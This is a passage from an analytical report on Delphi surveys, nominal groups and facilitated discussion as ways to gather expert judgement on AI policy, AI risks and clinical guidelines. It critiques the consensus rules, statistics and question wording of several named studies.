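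None of these differences on single statements was statistically significant, and with 25 company staff and 13 academics, only very large ones could have been. Schuett and colleagues found a highly significant difference between the two groups across all statements together. However, their test statistic cannot exceed 325 (25 × 13) if each person counts once, and they report 325,295, so they must have counted every rating as a separate observation. This overstates the certainty, because ratings by the same person tend to resemble one another. The pattern is still a useful hint for designing later panels, which could report results by group and recruit enough people in each to compare them.

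### How feasibility ratings age

A panellist who thought compulsory audits were desirable in 2024 may well think so for years, but judgements of whether a policy is feasible or likely can go out of date within months because they depend on who is in government and what lawmakers have recently done.

Ojanen and colleagues closed their second round on 18 June 2024. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August, according to the law firm Cooley (2026), so the panel made its predictions before anyone had applied the law. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying some of the Act's strictest parts through the Digital Omnibus, a plan to simplify EU digital law (Euronews, 2025). The European Parliament approved the AI part of the plan in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of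 EU rules*. That part took effect on 27 July.

Duties for many "high-risk" systems, such as those that analyse CVs or assess loan applications, now begin in December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws already regulate begin in August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, attributes the delay partly to trouble with the technical standards that companies need to comply with the Act. This is consistent with the panel's view that implementation would matter more than the wording of the law. It is less consistent with the panel's trust in updates, which 14 of 18 panellists had called important for keeping the Act future-proof, because the first big update postponed many of the Act's duties.

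The AI Office did better than the panel's lukewarm expectations. According to Orrick, the same amendments made it the only supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. They also clarified its inspection powers. These changes don't show whether the office has the resources to use its powers, and the panel's five-year period runs until 2029.

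Even the researchers' own commentary was soon outdated. In December 2025, they warned that the Digital Omnibus could deprive authorities of tools for enforcing the AI Act. They cited the proposal on data protection and other digital laws, which was still under negotiation in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). The companion proposal on the AI Act delayed obligations but strengthened the central enforcer.

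Ojanen and colleagues also wrote that events had borne out the panel's doubts about severe restrictions on large models. Six months later, on 12 June 2026, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes. The Delphi statement had no date, no named actor and no definition of "severely", so there is no way to decide whether this export-control order counts as a severe restriction "due to safety concerns".

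The Forecasting Research Institute had asked its own experts a more specific question, whether the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the *initial public release* of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25 per cent chance by 2028, 50 per cent by 2030 and 75 per cent by 2034. The institute could say immediately that the June order did not count, because both models had already been released. Forecasts like these can also be wrong, but readers will be able to check them.

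Events in the United States have so far mostly matched the RAND panel's expectations. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and that almost 150 became law. The bills covered subjects ranging from deepfakes and biased decisions to rogue AI, so the total is weak evidence of how many could prevent a catastrophe.

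The White House and leading AI companies released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in autumn 2026. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path to self-regulation but said it leaves questions unanswered. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that it lets the companies decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. The agreement supports the panel's judgement that voluntary measures were achievable, but its existence does not show whether they work, which is Wheeler's concern.

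Mandatory audits were still under debate in June 2026, when the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) was examining a proposed federal framework with third-party audits among its most important requirements. The institute's commentary described the proposal as a sequence of steps with "unstated prerequisites". Those prerequisites would remain a practical obstacle even if Congress were eager to act.

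The political obstacle to an audit law may have shrunk since RAND's panel answered, when Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, though an audit law would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. In the invented example above, raising the chance of an audit law from one in ten to two in ten put compulsory audits ahead of voluntary standards. Nobody knows whether the real chance has risen that much, and RAND's panellists, who were looking five to ten years ahead, may already have allowed for a change of majority.

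To see whether feasibility ratings have changed, organisers could put just those questions to the same panel again after an election or a major new law. The answers would be more useful if panellists rated technical and political obstacles separately and estimated the probability of a specific event happening by a specific date.

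## Delphi studies that rate AI risks, responsibilities and ethics

Experts may agree on the risks of AI and who is responsible for preventing them even when they disagree about what to do. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about both risks and responsibility in a three-round Delphi survey. They found strong agreement on some questions and very little on others. In *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*, Stahl, Brooks and colleagues (2023) sought consensus through a three-stage study but did not reach it. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies mostly asked different kinds of question. When both studies asked experts to pick three items from a list, neither panel came close to agreeing.

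### 272 experts and 24 risks

The organisers of the larger study, from MIT and the University of Queensland, recruited people in 37 countries. Candidates needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. The organisers invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's suggestion, and 163 of them (20 per cent) completed the survey, well below the lowest acceptance rate that Gordon expected. Other participants put themselves forward on a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may worry about AI more than other experts do.

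Of the 227 panellists whose type of employer was published, 69 per cent worked for universities or other research organisations. Only 9 worked for a leading AI company and 12 for a government. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 panellists (79 per cent) completed all three.

The 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of published descriptions of AI risks, and ranged from toxic content to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Panellists rated how severe each risk was, how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors of the economy were to it, and how responsible each actor was for dealing with it. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. This rule keeps out uninformed guesses, but it makes the risks harder to compare because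 a different group rated each one. People who specialise in a risk may also consider it more serious than others do.

### Probabilities for severity, a threshold for everything else

Panellists rated vulnerability and responsibility on a scale from 1 to 5. For severity, they distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. More than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or the global collapse of democracy would each count as catastrophic.

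Saeri and colleagues published the panel's average distribution of severity for each risk instead of applying a consensus threshold, because a single rating would have hidden how uncertain each panellist was. If panellists had to choose one level, someone who thinks that AI fraud will almost certainly do moderate damage might give it the same rating that someone else gives AI-designed weapons, which they think will probably do no damage but could kill millions.

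But averaging hides disagreement between panellists. An average of 20 per cent could mean that ten people each gave a catastrophe a 20 per cent chance, or that two were certain of it and eight ruled it out. The published confidence intervals give some idea of the spread. For "dangerous capabilities", such as deception or weapons design, the average chance of catastrophe was 21.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 16.9 to 26.4. About 120 people claimed expertise in this risk. If that many rated it, the interval implies a standard deviation of roughly 27 percentage points. That is larger than the average, so many panellists must have given figures well below 21.5 per cent and some must have gone far above it. This fits the organisers' observation that panellists differed most about the chance of a catastrophe.

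The panel's average estimate gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody adds safeguards. With "pragmatic" safeguards, five risks stayed above 10 per cent. The organisers kept the description of these safeguards short, and they accept that panellists may have imagined different policies. They also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do.

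The study gives three versions of its consensus rule for vulnerability and responsibility. The methods section requires at least 90 per cent of ratings to be within one point of the median and over 60 per cent to be exactly on it. In the supplement's design notes, the second figure is over 50 per cent. The captions of the charts that mark consensus mention only the 90 per cent condition.

The missing half can change the result. Suppose 30 per cent of raters choose 3, 40 per cent choose 4 and 30 per cent choose 5. Every rating is within one point of the median of 4, so the charts would show a consensus, but there would not be one under either of the fuller versions. The organisers had added the condition about the median because they did not want to declare consensus when a panel was evenly split across three points.

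### Agreement on who is responsible

Panellists agreed most clearly about responsibility. For nearly all the risks, the median rating was 4 or 5 for both developers of general-purpose models (models that people can adapt to many tasks) and governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards bodies). Members of the public affected by AI mostly received a 2 or 3. The order was roughly reversed for vulnerability, with AI users and the public at 4 or 5 for almost every risk. Several panellists argued that developers make the design choices that everyone else depends on. One compared developers to social media platforms, which can do more about false information than the individuals who share it.

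Panellists could rate both developers and governments as "primarily responsible", and many evidently did, so the result does not show which should act if the other fails to. The panel also included few people from AI developers or governments. More company staff might have changed the rating for governments, since company staff in the survey by Schuett and colleagues were less keen on involving the state.

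Panellists reached consensus most often when the median rating was 5 ("extremely vulnerable"). They did so for 81 per cent of these combinations of actor and risk, compared with 14 per cent of those with a median of 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). How to interpret this difference depends on which version of the consensus rule was used, which Saeri and colleagues do not specify for these figures. One version requires more than 50 per cent of ratings to equal the median. A combination with a median of 5 meets that requirement almost automatically, because about half its ratings or more must be 5s, whereas 3s can be a small minority of the ratings when the median is 3. That requirement would therefore produce more consensus at the top of the scale even if experts disagreed just as much there.

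The 90 per cent condition should instead make consensus easier to reach when the median is 3, because three ratings are within one point of 3 and only two are within one point of 5. If the organisers used this condition alone, the gap between 81 and 14 per cent is strong evidence that experts really disagree more about the middle cases. A median of 3 does not show in either version that experts consider an actor moderately vulnerable. If nine of twenty people answer 1, nine answer 5 and only two answer 3, the median is still 3.

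The panel had no shared top concern. Panellists could choose up to three of the 24 risks that worried them most, and 26.8 per cent named the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralisation followed with 23.5 per cent and large-scale disinformation with 22.1 per cent. If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have received about 12.5 per cent, less than half the leading share. The percentages match counts out of 213 people, about as many as finished the third round, and cannot all be shares of 272.

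Overlapping categories may also have split the vote. "Loss of consensus reality", in which people no longer share a set of facts, received 21.6 per cent. If the organisers had merged it with large-scale disinformation, the combined risk would have received between 22 and 44 per cent, depending on how many people chose both. No risk clearly ranks first on severity either, since the averages for the top five all lie between 3.44 and 3.49 on the five-point scale.

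### What the rounds changed

Between rounds, the organisers showed panellists other people's comments, summaries of those comments and charts of the group's ratings. It is hard to say how much this influenced the panel, because none of the study's 14 supplementary files tabulates the changes from round to round.

The comments in the supplement show how some panellists reacted. One raised the responsibility rating they gave developers after deciding that developers have to tell customers what a model can and cannot do reliably. Another still thought that companies deploying AI were extremely vulnerable after reading the other comments. A third kept a second-round judgement that environmental harm stays limited where companies manage it well. The organisers picked comments that were clear, concrete and distinct, so counting them would not show how common each reaction was.

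The questionnaire also made it easier to keep a rating than to change it, because the organisers pre-filled panellists' earlier answers in later rounds to save them time. A panellist who weighed the opposing arguments and kept a rating left the same record as one who clicked past the question, so even a full count of unchanged answers would include both.

A table of first-round results would at least show whether the panel already agreed on developers' responsibility before anyone saw the group's ratings.

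### The item on harm to AI systems

One of the 24 risks was "AI welfare and rights", which covers the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient (able to feel). None of the ten areas of harm on the severity scale included harm to an AI system. Panellists were told to use the column on human and civil rights and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate". AI systems were also missing from the list of actors whose vulnerability the panel rated.

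The 48 people who claimed expertise in the subject had to decide for themselves what they were rating, and their comments show at least three interpretations:

- One panellist considered harm to the systems themselves. This person thought it over 99.999 per cent likely that there would be none, but that otherwise the suffering could far exceed that of all factory farming.
- Another thought current systems very probably had no welfare to protect, and expected harm to come from people who wrongly believed that they did.
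- A third rated the developers of general-purpose models as the only vulnerable actors, because they would have to answer for having created a conscious being.

Panellists who hold these interpretations can give the same number for opposite reasons. Suppose two panellists put most of their points on "minor" harm. One may mean that AI systems will suffer slightly, while the other means that people will make some foolish decisions out of concern for machines that feel nothing. The first is a reason to protect AI systems and the second is a reason not to, so the average of their answers has no clear meaning.

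Saeri and colleagues left the item out of their main charts, put its ratings in the supplement, and warned readers not to take the low scores as a judgement that the risk is unimportant. This was the right decision, and they could make it only because they had collected written reasons. From the ratings alone, it would have looked as if experts had considered the risk and dismissed it.

Splitting the item into three questions could have solved this problem, which more raters would not have fixed. The organisers could have asked how likely it is that AI systems will be able to suffer by 2030, how much harm they would suffer if so, and how much harm people will do by being wrong about whether AI systems can suffer. Six experts tested the survey in advance, thinking aloud as they answered, but the item still went out as a single question.

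### Disagreement about facts and about morals

Saeri and colleagues regard their panel's disagreement about vulnerability as largely factual, since better evidence could in principle show who is exposed to a risk, and its disagreement about responsibility as largely moral. Their example of a moral disagreement is whether companies that supply computing power should answer for harm that arises when many AI systems interact. More data cannot settle this, because the answer depends on how much blame someone attaches to a distant cause and on where liability ought to fall. They think the Delphi method exposes such disagreements without resolving them, and they suggest adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on the question, as a possible next step.

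The distinction is useful, but it matches the two rating scales only roughly. The organisers defined responsibility as a combination of obligation (who should take the lead), capability (who has the skills and resources) and causal influence (who contributes to the harm). Only obligation is plainly a moral matter, and researchers could investigate the other two empirically.

Two comments on discrimination by AI show how factual claims and value judgements get mixed up. One panellist considered infrastructure providers, such as cloud companies, highly responsible because many developers just switch on the provider's tool for detecting bias and trust it to work. Another could not see how to hold these providers responsible for anything without sacrificing privacy. The first comment makes a factual claim that could be checked by asking developers what they do, while the second is about whether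 holding providers responsible would be worth the loss of privacy.

Some of the disagreement may come from a broad definition rather than from different factual or moral views. The organisers defined infrastructure providers to include both companies that supply data and companies that supply computing power, and panellists commented that the two have different responsibilities. Panellists could therefore disagree only because they had different companies in mind. The organisers accept this criticism, and also that they did not ask separately who could act and who should. Three separate ratings would show which disagreements further research might reduce, but would lengthen an already long survey.

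### A study of AI ethics that ended without consensus

Stahl and colleagues wanted to know which ethical and human rights problems of AI were most pressing and which measures against them should come first. They compiled a list of 1,200 experts and invited 231 of them, most with European ties. They received 41 usable answers in the first stage, 26 in the second and 43 in the third.

In the first stage, which began in October 2019, panellists answered open questions. They most often named lack of transparency (19 mentions), loss of privacy (17) and bias (17) as problems, and regulation (18) as an existing remedy. The organisers sent them a 14-page summary of the answers. In the second stage, panellists rated the problems, then rated 52 possible measures from 1 to 5 for desirability, feasibility and probability. In the third, held in autumn 2020, they chose three measures for immediate action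 from the 15 with the highest overall scores.

The panel thought that misuse of personal data affected the most people, bias was the most significant problem, and job losses would attract the most public debate. Its ratings of measures surprised the organisers. Investigative journalism scored highest (4.48), followed by the exchange of good practice (4.43) and education campaigns (4.19). None of the 18 regulatory measures reached the top 15, and 12 were in the bottom 15.

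This is partly because the overall score was the average of desirability, feasibility and probability. Suppose a panellist gives a new law 5 for desirability, 3 for feasibility and 2 for probability, and gives newspaper investigations 4, 5 and 5. The law averages 3.3 and the investigations 4.7, although the panellist wants the law more. Such an average favours things that are already happening. However, the regulatory measures also had the lowest average for desirability, so the formula cannot be the whole explanation.

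The wording of the items may also have contributed. The regulatory list included a compensation fund for smart robots and an EU register of advanced robots, two measures that many supporters of AI legislation might reject. "Education campaigns" are easier to approve of because the phrase does not commit anyone to a specific action. No regulatory measure made the shortlist, so panellists in the third stage could not choose one even if they thought it essential.

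Their choices in that stage were quite different from the earlier ratings. Methods for systematically testing AI systems received the most votes, 16 from 43 people (37 per cent), after scoring only 3.90 in the second stage. Investigative journalism fell from first place to joint eleventh, with 5 votes. At least 17 of the 43 people had not taken part in the second stage, but a change of this kind is not surprising. Respondents could rate journalism highly without lowering their ratings of other options, but choosing it as one of three priorities meant leaving another option out.

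Even supporters of testing did not agree on who should do it. Their suggestions included "global experts", "Europe", "industries" and an "AI coalition".

Stahl and colleagues suggest that consensus was lacking because "AI" covers too many different technologies to be a useful starting point, and because the problems and remedies depend on one another. For example, a law may rely on technical standards, and better protection of personal data may also affect discrimination. They recommend asking how to shape whole systems of companies, users and regulators instead of matching single problems with single remedies.

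Both explanations are plausible, but neither is sufficient, because Saeri and colleagues' panel considered an equally broad and interconnected subject and still agreed about who bears responsibility. The earlier study's design gave its panel much less opportunity to agree.

### Why one panel agreed and the other did not

| | Saeri and colleagues | Stahl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | 272 people, of whom 214 completed all rounds | 41, 26 and 43 answers |
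| Main questions | How severe is each risk, and who is vulnerable or responsible? | Which problems and measures matter most? |
| Did panellists rate the same items again after feedback? | Yes | No |
| Consensus threshold | At least 90% within one point of the median, plus a second condition in some versions | None stated |
| Most popular answer when panellists chose up to three | 26.8% (from 24 risks) | 37% (from 15 measures) |

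The two studies were most alike when they asked panellists to choose from a list, and in both the leading item did about twice as well as chance. In the smaller study, random choices of three measures from 15 would have given each measure 20 per cent. Choosing three items from a long list spreads the votes even among people with similar views. If Saeri and colleagues had asked for the single most responsible actor, the panel might well have split between developers and governments.

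Conversely, the ethics panel may have agreed more than its organisers realised. The organisers reported average ratings for the second stage, not the share of respondents near the median. They also gave confidence intervals of between 0.14 and 0.2 points. With 26 respondents, intervals that narrow would require a standard deviation of no more than about half a point, which would be close agreement on a five-point scale. However, the organisers may have pooled the ratings of many items, in which case the intervals are little guide to agreement on any one measure. They set no consensus threshold, so "no consensus" was a judgement about the results as a whole. A rule like the 90 per cent condition might have produced a long list of agreed items.

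Feedback could also have contributed. Stahl and colleagues' panellists saw summaries but never answered the same question twice, so the study could not produce or measure convergence. Its ethical approval allowed the organisers to collect only anonymous data, so they could not link one person's answers across stages. Saeri and colleagues' panellists could revise their answers, but without the first-round results nobody can say how much of their agreement came from revising.

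The panels also had different workloads. In the larger study, people skipped risks they did not know. In the ethics study, each panellist had to give 156 ratings for the 52 measures alone, and Stahl and colleagues believe the difficulty of this second stage reduced the number of responses. Tired panellists probably answer less carefully, which adds random disagreement.

Whether a panel agrees may depend most on what it is asked. It is easier to agree that governments are responsible for dealing with a risk than to agree on what they should do about it. Saeri and colleagues did not ask their panel which remedies would work, the question that divided the other panel.

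### How later work used the ratings

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the 272-expert study, says that experts "point to three implications": stronger controls, enforceable rules for developers, and international coordination with structural reform. The panel did not rate these implications, though the organisers can argue for all three from its ratings. A panellist could hold developers primarily responsible and still prefer voluntary standards, as RAND's panel did.

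In September 2026, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used the panel's ratings to look for gaps in US federal policy. Their team included three of the five researchers who had led the Delphi study. They took 684 federal documents on AI, both proposed and enacted, which a language model had classified by the risks and sectors they mentioned. For each risk and sector, they calculated

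gap = (vulnerability rating − 1) ÷ 4 − share of the documents on that risk that mention the sector

The division puts the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Finance, for example, had a median rating of 5 for fraud and scams, but only 20 per cent of the documents on that risk mention the sector, which gives a gap of about 0.8. Hung and colleagues then combined the gaps for all 24 risks into one score per sector. They also calculated a second score that accounted for how much detail the documents gave. Finance and health care had the largest gaps on that score.

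The subtraction treats a vulnerability rating and a share of documents as if they had the same unit. A rating of 3 becomes 0.5, so a "moderately vulnerable" sector has no gap only if half the documents mention it, and nothing in the panel's answers supports that standard. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that the two quantities are not comparable and present the scores only as a ranking of sectors. They also say that a large gap does not prove a lack of regulation, because their collection leaves out most general laws, including many that banks and hospitals must follow.

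The meaning of "vulnerable" is another difficulty. One Delphi panellist said finance was vulnerable partly because of its "regulatory exposure" when AI systems fail. To the extent that others thought the same way, finance was rated highly because it is already heavily regulated, yet the gap score treats that rating as a sign that finance may need more attention.

The analysis also includes the item on harm to AI systems. None of the 684 documents mentions AI welfare, so the whole vulnerability rating for that item counts as a gap in every sector. Hung and colleagues point out that this raises all the scores and can affect the order of the sectors, and they ran a separate check without the item. But their main scores include ratings that the Delphi organisers had left out of their charts because panellists interpreted the question inconsistently.

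## What facilitated discussion shows that ratings do not

Written comments in the 272-expert study showed that panellists had read the item on harm to AI systems in at least three ways. In a facilitated discussion, a live exchange led by someone who manages turns and questions but takes no side, a follow-up question might have exposed the confusion immediately. Follow-up questions can also bring out conditions, motives and possible compromises that don't fit on a rating scale. But people in a meeting can mislead as well as inform one another, and experiments on this have produced results as mixed as those on Delphi.

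### Behind fifteen agreeing votes

In the last round of the invented survey, 15 of 20 panellists agreed with compulsory independent audits before release. Suppose a facilitator now questions those 15 and gets these answers:

| Panellists | Hidden behind the rating | Question that brings it out | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Nothing important | "Would you vote for this exact sentence?" | Yes |
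| 3 | A different reading of "release" | "Does the rule cover a model that the company only uses itself?" | Yes, although the other 12 meant a public launch |
| 3 | A condition | "What would make you withdraw your support?" | An audit with no deadline |
| 2 | Opposed reasons | "What do you hope the audit would change?" | One wants slower releases, the other a certificate that helps to sell the model |
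| 2 | A trade | "What would you accept instead?" | A law that makes companies report serious incidents |
| 1 | An option nobody listed | "What rule would you write yourself?" | Public inspectors who work inside the company during training |

A company can use a powerful model in its own research for months before selling access to it. Three panellists want an audit before this internal use starts, and they had no reason to suspect from the survey that the others meant something else.

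The two panellists with opposed reasons can both support the statement, but they would probably disagree on a law, because one would want a long limit on audit time and the other a short one. If a bill had no deadline, the three panellists who insist on one would oppose it, and support would fall to 12 of 20 (60 per cent). A 60-day deadline would keep those three but might lose the panellist who wants slower releases, in which case support would fall to 14 (70 per cent). A minister who has to bargain with a hostile parliament would also want to know that two supporters would give up the audit in exchange for incident reports.

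The facilitator should put the same kinds of questions to the five who did not agree. One of the neutral panellists, for example, might support an audit with a deadline. Looking for hidden conditions in only one group skews the result, because those found among supporters can only make support look weaker and those found among opponents can only make it look stronger.

### What written reasons recover

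Delphi organisers could reply that they already ask for reasons, which is how the two readings of "independent" emerged in the invented panel. Turoff's separate feasibility scale and his "if A, then B" items would also capture some of the conditions. Anonymous writing may even reveal motives better than a meeting, since a company employee who supports audits to prevent something stricter is unlikely to admit it in front of campaigners.

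However, panellists only explain what they think needs explaining in their written rationales. Someone who takes "release" to mean a public launch won't think to say so, and will write about audits instead. Trades are hard to volunteer because they depend on what the other side offers. When a rationale raises a new question, the organisers usually have to wait until the next round to ask it, and the panellist may have quit by then. The lack of quick follow-up questions matters more here than the lack of speech. Organisers could also write to individual panellists between rounds, but with 20 panellists and 50 statements, they would have to choose which of 1,000 ratings to ask about.

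Medical panels have the same difficulty. Raine, Sanderson and Black point out in *Developing clinical guidelines* (2005) that a panel might call a treatment appropriate because it accepted a little evidence of a large benefit or a lot of evidence of a small one. They wanted organisers to record the panel's meeting and analyse what its members said, because they thought existing methods, including meetings, often left the reasons unclear. People outside a meeting may therefore not learn the panel's reasons unless someone asks for them and writes down the answers.

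### Four programmes and a budget for three

Ratings can also mislead when every panellist has understood every statement perfectly. Suppose a government is considering four AI safety programmes and can afford three. Each of 20 experts knows this and backs three:

| Experts | Auditor training | Incident database | Whistleblower office | Research grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
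| 6 to 10 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 11 to 15 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 16 to 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Support | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

If the threshold is at least 75 per cent, all four programmes pass. The organisers could truthfully report a consensus on each one, but no expert supports all four, and the government can't afford them all. Only five experts, or 25 per cent, choose each affordable package of three.

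A higher threshold would prevent this result. If each expert backs b programmes out of m, average support is b ÷ m, so the programmes can't all exceed that figure. Here the average is 3 ÷ 4, or 75 per cent, and a rule of "more than 75 per cent" would pass none of the four. But with ten programmes and money for nine, average support is 90 per cent, and all ten could pass a 90 per cent threshold if each had two opponents among the 20 experts.

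The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem extends well beyond budgets. Their theory of judgment aggregation covers how a group combines its members' yes-or-no judgements on connected statements. Suppose three experts all think that compulsory audits are worthwhile only if auditors can detect dangerous abilities *and* companies would act on the findings. The first expert believes both, the second only that auditors can detect the abilities, and the third only that companies would act. Each expert's views are consistent, but the group's majority views are not, because two of the three experts hold each belief and two of the three reject the audits that those beliefs would justify.

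List and Pettit showed that a group's judgements will sometimes be incomplete or inconsistent under any voting rule that meets three conditions that look modest. The rule must work for any consistent opinions the members might hold, count all members equally, and decide every statement in the same way from the votes on that statement alone. A consensus threshold leaves some judgements incomplete, because a statement with 60 per cent support is neither adopted nor rejected. It prevents contradictions only if it is high enough for the particular set of statements, which the organisers may not have checked.

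Experts sitting around a table would probably notice within minutes that they had recommended more than the budget allowed. They could then change the question, by voting on whole packages or by asking whether a programme could start a year late or at half its size. In this example a vote on packages would split four ways, so they would have to negotiate. The theorem still applies to discussion, since a group that talks for a day and then votes item by item can end up with the same four approvals.

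A Delphi survey can also do some of this, by listing packages in the questionnaire or asking panellists which programme they would cut first, but the organisers must know in advance which statements compete. Competition for money is easy to foresee, but policies also compete for legislators' time and for the few people qualified to carry them out. The 2023 survey of safety practices, for example, had no question about which ones a company should adopt first if it could not manage them all.

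### Ideas and satisfaction

A separate question is whether discussion helps people think of options that are not on the list. In 1974, Andrew Van de Ven and André Delbecq compared Delphi, nominal groups and ordinary discussion in 60 groups of seven people. Each group wrote a job description for student dormitory counsellors. Because the task had no correct answer, they counted the ideas and asked the members how satisfied they were.

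Nominal and Delphi groups produced many more ideas than ordinary discussion groups, with nominal groups slightly ahead. Members of nominal groups were also the most satisfied. *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* (McMillan, King and Tully, 2016) explains that members of a nominal group begin by thinking of ideas in silence. Delphi panellists also think of ideas alone, but people in an ordinary meeting do not. The additional ideas therefore seem to come from working alone, and the higher satisfaction from meeting. On this evidence, which counts ideas but does not measure their quality, an open first round would have been about as good as a meeting at finding the option of resident inspectors.

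Satisfaction matters if panel members will have to carry out the panel's recommendations. *Effectiveness of Nominal and Interacting Group Decision Processes* (1977) examined nine planning teams in which research and marketing staff had to agree on new products. The nominal process brought their ratings closer together but created no joint commitment. Discussion alone produced neither agreement nor commitment, and only a process that combined the two methods produced both. Regulators and companies that must run an audit scheme together are in a similar position, though nine teams is a small sample to generalise from.

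### The same treatments rated by post and in meetings

The most detailed comparison on questions of judgement comes from a research programme in England led by Rosalind Raine. *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics* (Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues, 2007) describes how family doctors and mental health professionals rated 64 statements from 1 to 9. One statement was that cognitive behavioural therapy is a good way to improve physical functioning in someone with irritable bowel syndrome and symptoms of depression. The other conditions were chronic back pain and chronic fatigue syndrome, and the other treatments were behavioural therapy, a brief form of psychodynamic therapy and antidepressants.

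Everyone completed the first round by post. For the second, 177 clinicians attended one of 16 facilitated meetings. They received their own earlier ratings and the distribution of their group's ratings, discussed the statements one by one, and rated them again in private. Another 169 clinicians, in four postal groups, received the same kind of figures and rated the statements again without discussion. They saw no written reasons for the ratings, so the study compares discussion with a minimal form of Delphi feedback.

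*A comparison of formal consensus methods used for developing clinical guidelines* (2006) matched the four postal groups with four of the nominal groups, for a total of 213 clinicians. The postal groups averaged about 42 members and the nominal groups about 11.

| | Postal Delphi groups | Nominal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Members per group | About 42 | About 11 |
| Agreement within groups | Looser in both rounds | Closer in both rounds |
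| Reliability (kappa) | 0.88 and 0.89 | 0.41 and 0.65 |
| Match with research evidence | No overall difference | No overall difference |

The nominal groups already agreed more closely in the first round, before anyone had met, so discussion can't have caused that difference. The team invited different people to the meetings and to the postal survey, and those willing to spend a day in a meeting may have been more alike. Ratings in a small group also tend to fall a little closer to the group's median, because each rating has more influence on it. The closer final agreement is therefore weak evidence that discussion produces consensus.

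The reliability figures measure how closely the judgements of similar groups matched. Kappa is 0 if two groups agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they agree perfectly. The nominal groups' kappa was 0.41, so one group's conclusions are a poor guide to another's.

But the postal groups were almost four times as large. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much more reliable a longer test will be, gives a rough idea of how much size alone might matter:

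predicted reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of the small group and k is 3.84, the ratio of 42.25 members to 11. The nominal groups' figures of 0.41 and 0.65 become 0.73 and 0.88. These are only approximations, because the formula applies to averages and correlations, not to medians and kappas. They suggest that size accounts for much of the postal groups' advantage, and possibly nearly all of it. Being able to use larger groups is still a practical advantage, because 42 people cannot hold a useful conversation about 64 statements. Even 11 people would need more than five hours to spend five minutes on each statement.

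According to Carpenter and colleagues, ratings shifted only slightly more in favour of treatment in the meetings than by post, an extra 0.15 points on a nine-point scale. Giving participants a review of the research had an effect of about the same size (0.16 points). Across both formats, the strongest influence on how much a person's rating changed was its distance from the group's median in the first round. For each point of distance, the second rating moved about 0.3 points back towards the median, though people with extreme views moved proportionally less.

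Differences between the professions largely remained. Mental health professionals began roughly 1.2 points more favourable to cognitive behavioural therapy than family doctors. Movement toward the median would have closed about a third of that gap, but this was partly offset by a separate rise in support that was 0.12 points larger among mental health professionals than among the doctors. Hutchings, Raine and colleagues (2005), in *An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement*, found that neither mixing the professions, nor a literature review, nor more generous assumptions about resources significantly changed how much the members of the 16 nominal groups disagreed.

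The ratings don't show why participants held their views, but recordings of the meetings suggested some reasons. Some clinicians doubted that any treatment would help with chronic fatigue syndrome, usually because they doubted that the condition existed, but on the questionnaire their low ratings looked like judgements about treatments. Some family doctors said they used principles of brief psychodynamic therapy in everyday practice, although few had much experience of the therapy itself. They and the specialists may have been rating different things under the same name, like the panellists who interpreted "release" differently.

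Knowing this did not make the meetings' conclusions better supported by research. The 16 nominal groups' final ratings agreed with the research evidence on only 51 per cent of 192 scenarios, and clinicians were more likely to follow the evidence when it matched what they already believed.

*Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* says that groups assessing the risk that research will be misused could plausibly reach radically different conclusions about the same project, even after hearing from the researchers. Reviewers often disagree because they know different things, so one remedy it suggests is giving them a list of the considerations that proved crucial in earlier assessments.

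### How discussion goes wrong

People in a meeting know who is speaking. If the head of a regulator calls compulsory audits unworkable, a junior researcher who hopes to work there has a reason to keep quiet. A facilitator can call on the junior person first and have everyone vote in private, as nominal groups do, but what people heard in the discussion can still affect their votes. Burton (1987), in *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity*, found that even slight negativity could significantly sway a nominal group's final vote. In a Delphi survey, the panel would receive the same objection without the regulator's name or tone of voice, alongside the opposing arguments.

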